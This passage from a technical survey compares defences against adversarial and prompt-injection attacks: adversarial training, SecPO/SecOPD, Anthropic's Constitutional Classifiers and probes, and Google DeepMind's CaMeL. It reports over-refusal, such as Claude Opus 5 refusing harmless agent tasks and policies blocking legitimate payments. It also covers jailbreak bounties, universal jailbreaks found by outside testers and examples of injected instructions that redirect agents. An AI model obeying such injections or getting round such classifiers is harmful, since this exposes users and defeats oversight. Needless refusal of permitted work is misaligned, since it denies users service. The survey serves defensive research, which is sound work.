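| Qwen 27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 27B, reinforcement learning | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The Llama results support Nasr and colleagues' diagnosis, since attacks made during training helped a great deal. The Qwen results complicate it, because Qwen learned from a fixed set of attacks made for a different model and, with the new loss, still ended up about as secure as Llama. The strength of the training attacks seems to matter most. With the old loss, the saved attacks helped Qwen less against two of the three test attacks than fresh ones helped Llama, but the models differ too much to say whether freshness was the reason.

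On 80 AgentDojo tasks, an attack counted as successful if any of up to 800 attempts worked. It succeeded on 65 tasks (81.3%) against the undefended Qwen model, 63 (78.8%) with Meta SecAlign and 7 (8.8%) with SecPO. Meta SecAlign barely helps at 800 attempts, but part of its decline from the fixed tests therefore comes from giving the attacker more attempts.

The improvement came with little or no loss of usefulness. Qwen's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. The share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when not under attack rose from 89.7% to 90.7%.

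I would treat 8.8% as a lower bound on the true risk, because no human attackers took part and people had beaten the automated search in the 2025 competition. The average successful attack cost only $34.90. In another set of agent tasks, the model also completed the user's own task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so a user might not notice the attack.

### Newer models and commercial ones

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) changes the training feedback instead of the attacks. Preference training rates an answer as a whole, even when only part of it obeys the injection. In SecOPD, the model answers an injected prompt, and the original model, given only the clean prompt, scores each word of that answer. Training then makes words that suit the user's request more likely and words that come from the injection less likely.

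An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. SecOPD's average usefulness stayed at 88.1%. But another adaptive attack, the genetic search, succeeded 86.7% of the time when Chen, Peng and colleagues tried it on SecOPD.

They then retrained SecOPD with their saved attacks and changed nothing else in the training data. The genetic search's success rate fell to 34.4%, and the reinforcement-learning attacker's fell to 0.4%. This is probably the cleanest evidence that stronger training attacks help, because the training method stayed the same.

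*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing these defences, found that those that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported substantial progress against prompt injection in 2026, but comparisons with their models are still rough. Chen, Peng and colleagues measured how often 1,838 fixed but strong injections succeeded, and found rates of 20.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7.6% against their own Qwen model. They cite 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in different agent software, which can affect the result, and newer models have since appeared.

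Security can also make a model less useful. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in one agent benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller undefended Qwen model. Chen, Peng and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's low score to excessive refusals.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that a model can protect itself. It tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, also leaked all the secrets. The only defence that did not fail used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets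 that the developer knows in advance, but recognising an unauthorised payment or a harmful answer is likely to be much harder.

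## Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a language model's conversations

No fixed rule can recognise every harmful answer, so developers often use a guard model, a separate model that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. Meta released one called Llama Guard in 2023. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, protects its Claude models against jailbreaks meant to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

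Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, mainly want to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs many good answers. In their simplified example, a novice with an unguarded model gets each step right 95% of the time and completes 50 steps about 7.7% of the time. If the classifiers lower the average success per step to 77%, the novice completes all 50 only about 0.0002% of the time. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people can retry a failed step, so the true benefit is probably much smaller.

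### From written rules to trained classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, written in plain English. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, for example, but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic turns the list into classifiers as follows:

1. A language model trained only to be helpful, with no training to refuse, writes questions for every category on the list and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
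2. Programs and language models vary these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The developers add a pool of harmless questions and answers.
4. They fine-tune one language model to classify users' inputs and another to classify the protected model's outputs.

Including examples generated from the list of allowed content made the classifiers over 40% more robust. The examples helped because the developers set the alarm thresholds to keep false positives below a limit, and a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without exceeding that limit.

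After the model writes each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 1.17% would have shown users harmful information before the system stopped the answer.

Whether the defence needs attack samples depends partly on the version. The prototype's training data included new attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. A later version left these attacks out because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process looked too much like forbidden content. But it kept the jailbreak-style rewriting in step 2, and Sharma and colleagues used a set of jailbreak attempts to choose its thresholds.

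*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that uses the same kind of synthetic data. One test included only conversations by human attackers whose work had never entered the training data, which suggests that other attackers' work had. The defence therefore needs attack samples, but most of them are automatic rewrites of synthetic questions. The developers also don't have to search for new attacks against the current classifier at every training step, as they would in adversarial training.

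### Results for the first two versions

The two versions from 2025 had different strengths, and it would be misleading to combine the robustness of one with the low cost of the other:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | all four kinds of weapons | chemical weapons |
| Refusals | about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computation | high | 23.7% |
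| Main test | people, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | no universal jailbreak | attack success cut from 86% to 4.4% |

Anthropic red-teamed the prototype by having people attack it. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions, and 183 people took an active part. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got answers to six questions in roughly full detail, across all their reports.

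That result is good, but the system that achieved it refused almost half of all requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered the same kinds of weapons and refused about 1.74% of traffic. It stopped more of a sample of the earlier attacks than the first system did, but nobody in the programme had designed attacks against it.

A public demo in February 2025 tested classifiers for chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded during the last two of the seven days. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. But a real attacker might keep going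 for longer.

The 23.7% of extra computation comes almost entirely from the input classifier. An average exchange on Claude.ai had about 19,300 tokens of input, including earlier messages and documents, and only about 600 tokens of output. Since the two classifiers were the same size, reading the input accounted for roughly 97% of their computation.

### Over-refusal

For a guard model, the equivalent of lost accuracy is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals amounts to 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

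However, the classifiers block people who work in chemistry much more often than they block users overall. In a sample of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test with graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

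### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further red-teaming revealed attacks in which the question or the answer looked harmless on its own. These attacks often make the protected model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the drop varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find attacks that reduce the model's capability less.

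A single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, replaced the two classifiers. It was more robust, but took 50% more compute to run because a larger model now had to check the outputs too.

To reduce the cost, they put a model about a third of the size in front of it. This first stage reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. A false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check, so the small model can be overcautious without annoying users. If checking everything with the larger classifier costs 1, the two stages together cost

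1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small model accounts for 77% of that, so the next step was to replace it with something even cheaper.

### Activation probes

A language model computes many thousands of activations for every token and normally discards them. An activation probe reuses them to detect harmful content. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates a weighted sum:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. A positive score means "harmful". For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

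Training is a little tricky because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin with many harmless tokens. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling those tokens harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give high scores more weight in the loss:

loss = Σₜ vₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), with vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

In this formula, z̄ₜ is the averaged score, y is the label and ℓ is the usual classification loss. Suppose a conversation has ten positions, and the probe's score is −4 at nine of them and +3 at one. The single high score gets 99% of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, the loss is only 0.08, compared with 3.6 if all positions counted equally. If it is harmless, the loss is 3.0 instead of 0.3. The loss therefore lets the probe treat a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalises a single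 confident false alarm. This suits a system in which one alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

On about 7,000 conversations from human red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its final output. These saved conversations are weak evidence for this claim, since the people who wrote them were probably not trying to fool a probe. Carlini and Wagner fooled image detectors that read a network's inner layers, but they could compute gradients through those detectors, which Claude's users can't do.

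Probes don't change the protected model's weights, but they need access to its internals, so only whoever runs the model can add one. The developer also has to train a new probe for each new model because its activations will be different.

### The final system compared with the earlier ones

In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with the probe weighted at 55%. The probe uses almost no compute, so total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 on the scale above, or roughly eightfold.

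Cunningham and colleagues ran a red-teaming programme for each design. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Relative cost | High-risk attacks found | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
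| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation when it guards Claude Opus 4. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no participant found a universal jailbreak.

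Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But its newer implementation of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the redesign seems to have reduced refusals by about a third. The rest of the drop must have come from other changes or from chance, since the 0.38% was based on few conversations.

The vulnerability rates are also based on few high-risk attacks. If the final system were no more robust than the original design, testers would still find at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original design. But this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards between programmes.

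These rates measure how rarely testers find a working attack, not how often that attack works once found. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly until the developer notices.

No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in full detail. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore partly reflects the skill and time of its participants.

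All these tests were adaptive, since people kept changing their attacks in response to the defence. They are therefore much more informative than tests with fixed prompts, on which many other filters had looked strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. But the tests were black-box and limited in time, and Anthropic designed, paid for and graded them. Black-box access is realistic for a model that runs only on a company's servers, but a well-funded attacker could spend far more time than a bounty hunter.

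### Outside tests in 2026

Government testers have had more success than the bounty participants. They found a universal jailbreak for earlier classifiers, which Anthropic says led it to restructure its safeguards. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated black-box attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

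Anthropic confirmed the result. The attack took months to develop, using accounts exempt from the bans that repeated alarms would normally trigger. Both companies have since added countermeasures. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because a classifier that checks each exchange separately can't detect systematic testing.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that attacks also evaded the exchange classifier, at rates of 92% to 100% on 25 harmful biology prompts, with little loss of the model's abilities. This is a serious weakness, even if few attackers have the necessary skill. Computer Weekly reported that the institute had found ways around every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

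Anthropic has since accepted more false alarms in exchange for security. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced classifiers that also cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is less frustrating than a refusal. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover more topics. But Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests to catch more of the harmful ones.

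According to SC Media, a public bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones in about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Other outside testers found a handful more jailbreaks, and the UK institute made progress towards a universal one in a brief test.

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to the model after a reported jailbreak prompted a US export-control order. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported its return on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

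Independent evidence on newer models may be harder to get. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left the institute out of pre-release testing.

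## CaMeL, which limits what an injected instruction can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind. CaMeL assumes that a language model will sometimes obey an instruction hidden in what it reads, so it uses ordinary software around the model to limit what that instruction can do. Adversarial training and guard models, by contrast, both rely on a model judging text correctly.

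### One request, step by step

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from the original paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An ordinary agent would decide what to do after reading the notes, so an instruction hidden in them could change its plans completely.

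CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The "privileged" model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which looks roughly like this:

```
notes = read_latest_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
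send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Here ask_reader calls the "quarantined" model, which can't use tools. It reads the notes and returns only a value, such as an email address. An interpreter, a conventional program, runs the five lines, calls the tools and stores the results where the privileged model can't see them.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete Bob's files, nothing happens, because no line of the program deletes files. An instruction to return a false email address is more dangerous, since the program does send an email. The two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 had no protection against this second attack.

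CaMeL adds that protection by giving every value labels, or "capabilities", that record where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Values computed from other values inherit their origins, so the interpreter can trace the address to the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the call and its labels, then allows or refuses it.

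A policy for emails might require that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. Bob's real address would pass, but if an attacker had substituted an outsider's address, the interpreter would block the email or ask the user. The attacker could still substitute another document's name. If Bob had permission to read that document too, the policy would allow the email and Bob would get the wrong file.

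### What CaMeL guarantees

Injected text can't make the agent call a tool unless the program already contains that call. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still change the values in the program and decide which of its existing branches runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, where an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan. It can only make an answer wrong, but the plan then uses that wrong answer.

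This guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection, so searching for better wording can't add an action, even though it helped adaptive attacks succeed 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign. But only the policies, not control-flow integrity, restrict what an email contains or who receives it.

The protection also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, because the privileged model follows it. The interpreter has to track the origins of data correctly, and someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to have duplicated and inconsistent rules. If a policy is too permissive, CaMeL will allow a harmful action even when the software works correctly.

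Wrong text can still reach the user. When the user asks for a summary, a hidden instruction can make the quarantined model write a false one, and there may be no further tool call for a policy to block. Tallam and Miller point out that the summary could repeat the attacker's instruction to the user, who might follow it.

Policies may also leave unclear cases to the user. In passages that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users and that prompt injection isn't fully solved. People who constantly have to approve emails and payments may start approving everything, including the attacker's request.

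### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL needs no attack samples and leaves the weights of both models unchanged, so it also works with rented models. The developer does have to add the interpreter, the policies and a description of the format of each tool's results to the software around the models. The privileged model needs the descriptions because it writes code for data it will never see. The quarantined model can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer, which would keep private documents away from the company that supplies the privileged model.

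CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites CaMeL's published result with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, where the agent completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks and no attacks succeeded. In the paper's own runs, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0%. The gap of about 29 points is only a rough estimate of the loss, because the figures come from different experiments. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, without naming the model.

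Estimates of how many extra tokens CaMeL uses also vary. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that it needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task. But the medians they list give ratios of only 1.8 for input and 2.2 for output, while the averages give 3.6 and 6.1. A minority of tasks must therefore use many more tokens than the rest.

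Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of the policies separately. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks:

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 378 of 382 |
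| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |

The policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a handful of additional attacks, though some attack runs didn't finish and 16 tasks is a small sample. These results probably understate the policies' value. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so planning in advance was usually enough to stop the attack. A real attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other kind of attack, which may only require changing a value in the program.

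Many banking tasks fail because the action the user wants looks just like an attack. To pay a bill stored in a file, the agent has to take the account number from that file. A policy that accepts only trusted account numbers blocks payment of both real and forged bills. The agent could ask the user to confirm the payment, but the user would then have more requests to approve.

Writing the program in advance also limits which tasks CaMeL can complete, even without policies. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, distinguish tasks that the same actions always solve from tasks whose right actions depend on the data. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" depends on the data, because nobody can list the necessary actions without reading the to-do list. CaMeL can prepare branches for cases that the privileged model foresees, but it can't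 add a new action after reading the list.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. With policies off, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write programs that anticipate more cases, so this part of the loss may continue to shrink, but better planning won't help when a policy forbids an action the user wants.

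### Simpler ways to restrict an agent

Many agents do a narrow job and don't need all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How the agent works | What injected data can still change |
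|---|---|---|
| Action selector | picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | none of the agent's actions |
| Plan, then execute | fixes its tool calls before reading any data | the contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | uses a separate model to read each document and return a simple answer, such as yes or no | the answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | plans with one model and reads with another | the values that the reading model returns |
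| Code, then execute | writes a whole program first, as CaMeL does | the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | removes the user's message before writing the reply | not covered, as this design guards against instructions in the user's message |

A customer-service assistant that only links to an order or a settings page can use an action selector, which doesn't need to track where data came from. An assistant that handles email and files needs more freedom, so CaMeL's labels and policies are more useful for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that fully general agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

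A filter is easier to add than any of these designs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to clean each tool result before the agent read it. With GPT-4o, the filter stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, about 20 points more than CaMeL's published figure. But some of the researchers' stronger attacks got past the filter. A filter may be a good choice where occasional failures are tolerable, but it can't guarantee that an injection won't trigger a new action.

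FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, also labels data and checks policies, but it plans one step at a time. It hides only data that would restrict the agent's later actions, and a quarantined model can extract limited facts from the hidden data. FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when it had suitable policies. Its hiding mechanisms lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent when the policies were off.

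### Extensions and criticisms in 2026

CaMeL normally checks a policy only when the program reaches the action, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program can reach that action without approval, CaMeLoT reports the path, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. Because CaMeLoT is designed to overestimate what loops might do, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

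Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that untrusted text in one agent's results could become part of the next agent's request, which the privileged model treats as trusted. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with separate CaMeL agents. No attack succeeded once they sent instructions and untrusted values through different channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks are probably too weak to test the strongest models.

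Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that programs for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, because the privileged model has to prepare for screens it can't see. On 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, CaMeL completed 28% with one attempt each and 57% with up to five, assuming that someone could pick out the successful attempt.

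False information on the screen could still send the program down the wrong branch, for instance to a malicious website, and neither of the two extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried reliably prevented this. Policies are also harder to write for these agents because a click can do almost anything, depending on where it lands, whereas an action called "send email" has a clear meaning.

Garby and colleagues criticise how CaMeL tracks the origins of values, because its interpreter can miss a value's dependence on a branch the program skipped. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* likewise finds that labels which follow data but ignore branching aren't enough for some programs. CaMeL also restarts failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so repeated failures can reveal private information.

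To avoid such gaps, Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its protections always on. However, the agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data, so the higher completion rate isn't all due to better tracking. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

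*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) puts the controls outside the agent. The agent receives reference numbers and short summaries instead of sensitive data, and a separate program carries out only the exact request a policy has approved. With GPT-4o mini, 0.64% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1% without protection.

### Why this doesn't help a classifier

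A designer can often separate an agent's work into choosing actions, which may require only the user's request, and reading data. An image classifier's work can't be divided this way, because its entire input may come from an attacker and its only output, the label, has to depend on that input.

In CaMeL's terms, a classifier is already a quarantined model, because it has no tools and can only return a value. But that value is what the attacker wants to change. Tracking its origin would show that the label came from an untrusted photograph, which is true whether or not someone has altered it. CaMeL also can't certify that small changes leave the label the same, as randomized smoothing can. A larger system can limit what happens after a classification, for example by requiring a second check before it unlocks a door, but this doesn't make the classifier harder to fool.

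## The eight defences compared on the four questions

None of the eight defences does well on all four questions. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, that no defence against altered images combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness. The table also compares the resources needed to run each defence, because some defences take few resources to build but many to use.

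| Defence | Attack samples needed | Change to the model | Cost on ordinary inputs | Result of the strongest known attacks | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | new ones at every training step, 500 million for the best CIFAR-10 model | retrains all weights | about 6 to 8 points of accuracy on average on CIFAR-10, perhaps 1 to 2 for the best model | 73.71% robust accuracy (CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, white-box) | none in use; training takes about nine times the computation |
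| Defensive distillation | none | trains a replacement network | at most about half a point at T = 20 | 100% attack success (CIFAR-10, white-box, average l-infinity change 0.023) | none in use; two networks to train |
| MagNet | none | none; adds autoencoders in front | 0.3 points on MNIST, 3.8 on CIFAR-10 | 100% attack success (CIFAR-10, autoencoder weights secret, average l2 change 0.45) | extra network passes for every image |
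| DiffPure | none, though they help in choosing the noise level | none; adds a diffusion model in front | about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on ImageNet | about 45% to 50% robust accuracy with one try, 17% with many (CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, white-box) | 190 times as long per CIFAR-10 image |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | none | none; adds a denoiser and a vote | 5.8 points on ImageNet, 9.8 on CIFAR-10 at the lowest noise | at least 71.1% correct against any attack within l2 0.5 (ImageNet) | about 100 noisy copies per prediction, 10,000 or more per certificate |
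| Meta SecAlign | about 19,000 simulated injections, made once | fine-tunes the weights | at most 2.7 points on any of eight tests | 96% attack success (AgentDojo, automated adaptive attack) | none |
| Constitutional Classifiers | synthetic jailbreaks and some human ones | weights unchanged, but the probe reads activations | refuses 0.05% of real traffic | one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries (people, black-box); elsewhere, 92% to 100% evasion of an exchange classifier on 25 prompts | about 1% more computation |
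| CaMeL | none | weights unchanged, but new software around them | roughly 29 points fewer tasks completed with GPT-4o | no injection can add a tool call; 0% success for AgentDojo's fixed attacks | about twice the tokens for a typical task, more on average |

### Why the rows don't form a ranking

The attack results measure different things. Adversarial training's 73.71% is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tested, so a better attack might lower it. No attack within the radius can push smoothing's accuracy below 71.1%. Meta SecAlign's 96% is the attacker's success rate, and the one jailbreak in 198,000 queries shows how rarely testers found a working attack.

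The attackers also had different knowledge and access. MagNet's attackers did not know the autoencoders' weights, DiffPure's knew everything except the random numbers, and those attacking Constitutional Classifiers saw only the system's replies. Even for a single defence, such as DiffPure, the number of tries the attacker gets can completely change the result.

A few of the defences can be compared directly. Adversarial training and DiffPure both faced white-box attacks on the same kind of images with the same budget, and the gap of more than 20 points between them is too large to be explained by the choice of network. The AgentDojo results for Meta SecAlign and CaMeL are not directly comparable, because Meta SecAlign's 96% comes from an attack designed around it and CaMeL's 0% comes from attacks written in advance. Against fixed attacks, Meta SecAlign's figure was 1.9%.

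Losses in performance on ordinary inputs aren't much easier to compare, because a refused request, a misclassified photograph and an unfinished office task are different kinds of failure. Only the operator can judge how much each one matters.

### What yes-or-no tables hide

Older comparisons often reduce these four questions to a single word. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) catalogues about fifty defences and has a column headed "Defeated", which contains "yes" for 37 of them, "no" for two and a dash for the rest.

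Both "no" entries are doubtful. One is random resizing and padding, which Athalye and colleagues had reduced to 0% accuracy in a paper that the catalogue cites. The other is Fortified Networks, which puts denoising autoencoders between a network's layers. Serban and colleagues describe it in their own text as ineffective against adaptive attacks.

The "yes" for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training rests on an attack by Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. The defended network classified handwritten digits, and its training covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit and instead kept the l1 and l2 distances small, which favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. They made the altered digits using three undefended networks, then tested them on the defended one. In the most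 successful setting, the defended network gave the wrong label the attackers had chosen 98.5% of the time, but the most heavily altered pixel typically changed by the full range from black to white.

That result is consistent with the original claim, which covered only changes of up to 0.3, but it shows how limited the claim is. Sharma and Chen's altered digits looked cleaner than PGD's at a similar l-infinity distance, so that distance is a poor guide to what people notice. They couldn't simply train for larger changes either, because raising the limit to 0.4 cut the network's accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.16% to 11.35%, about what it would get by giving the same answer every time.

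*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), published the same year as the catalogue, described Mądry and colleagues' defence as the only one that white-box attacks had not broken. Both verdicts are defensible because they refer to different threat models, a difference that a column of "yes" or "no" entries can't show.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) improved on this format by naming the paper that bypassed each defence, so readers can check what the attack did. It lists Mądry and colleagues' defence as bypassed by Athalye and colleagues, although they had found that the defence kept 47% accuracy. A footnote adds that this defence is still considered the state of the art. Machado and colleagues also class it as gradient masking, but Athalye and colleagues found no sign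 of that.

A dash in their table means they found no published attack, perhaps because the defence is strong or because nobody had tried to break it. Three defences that the 2018 catalogue marks as defeated, including the detector SafetyNet, have a dash in 2020. So does ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues broke that year.

A number is no better than a verdict for comparing defences if it comes from the wrong test. In 2025, Chattopadhyay and colleagues published a table listing a "best performance" for 17 image defences. Defensive distillation gets 95.8% and MagNet 94%, both on MNIST, while adversarial training gets 83.5% on images of house numbers. Defensive distillation and MagNet have both been broken, and adversarial training has held up best, so a reader who picked the highest of these figures would choose a broken defence. The table has no column for adaptive attacks, and in four rows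 the figure comes from a dataset that the row doesn't list.

### An unchanged model usually costs more to run

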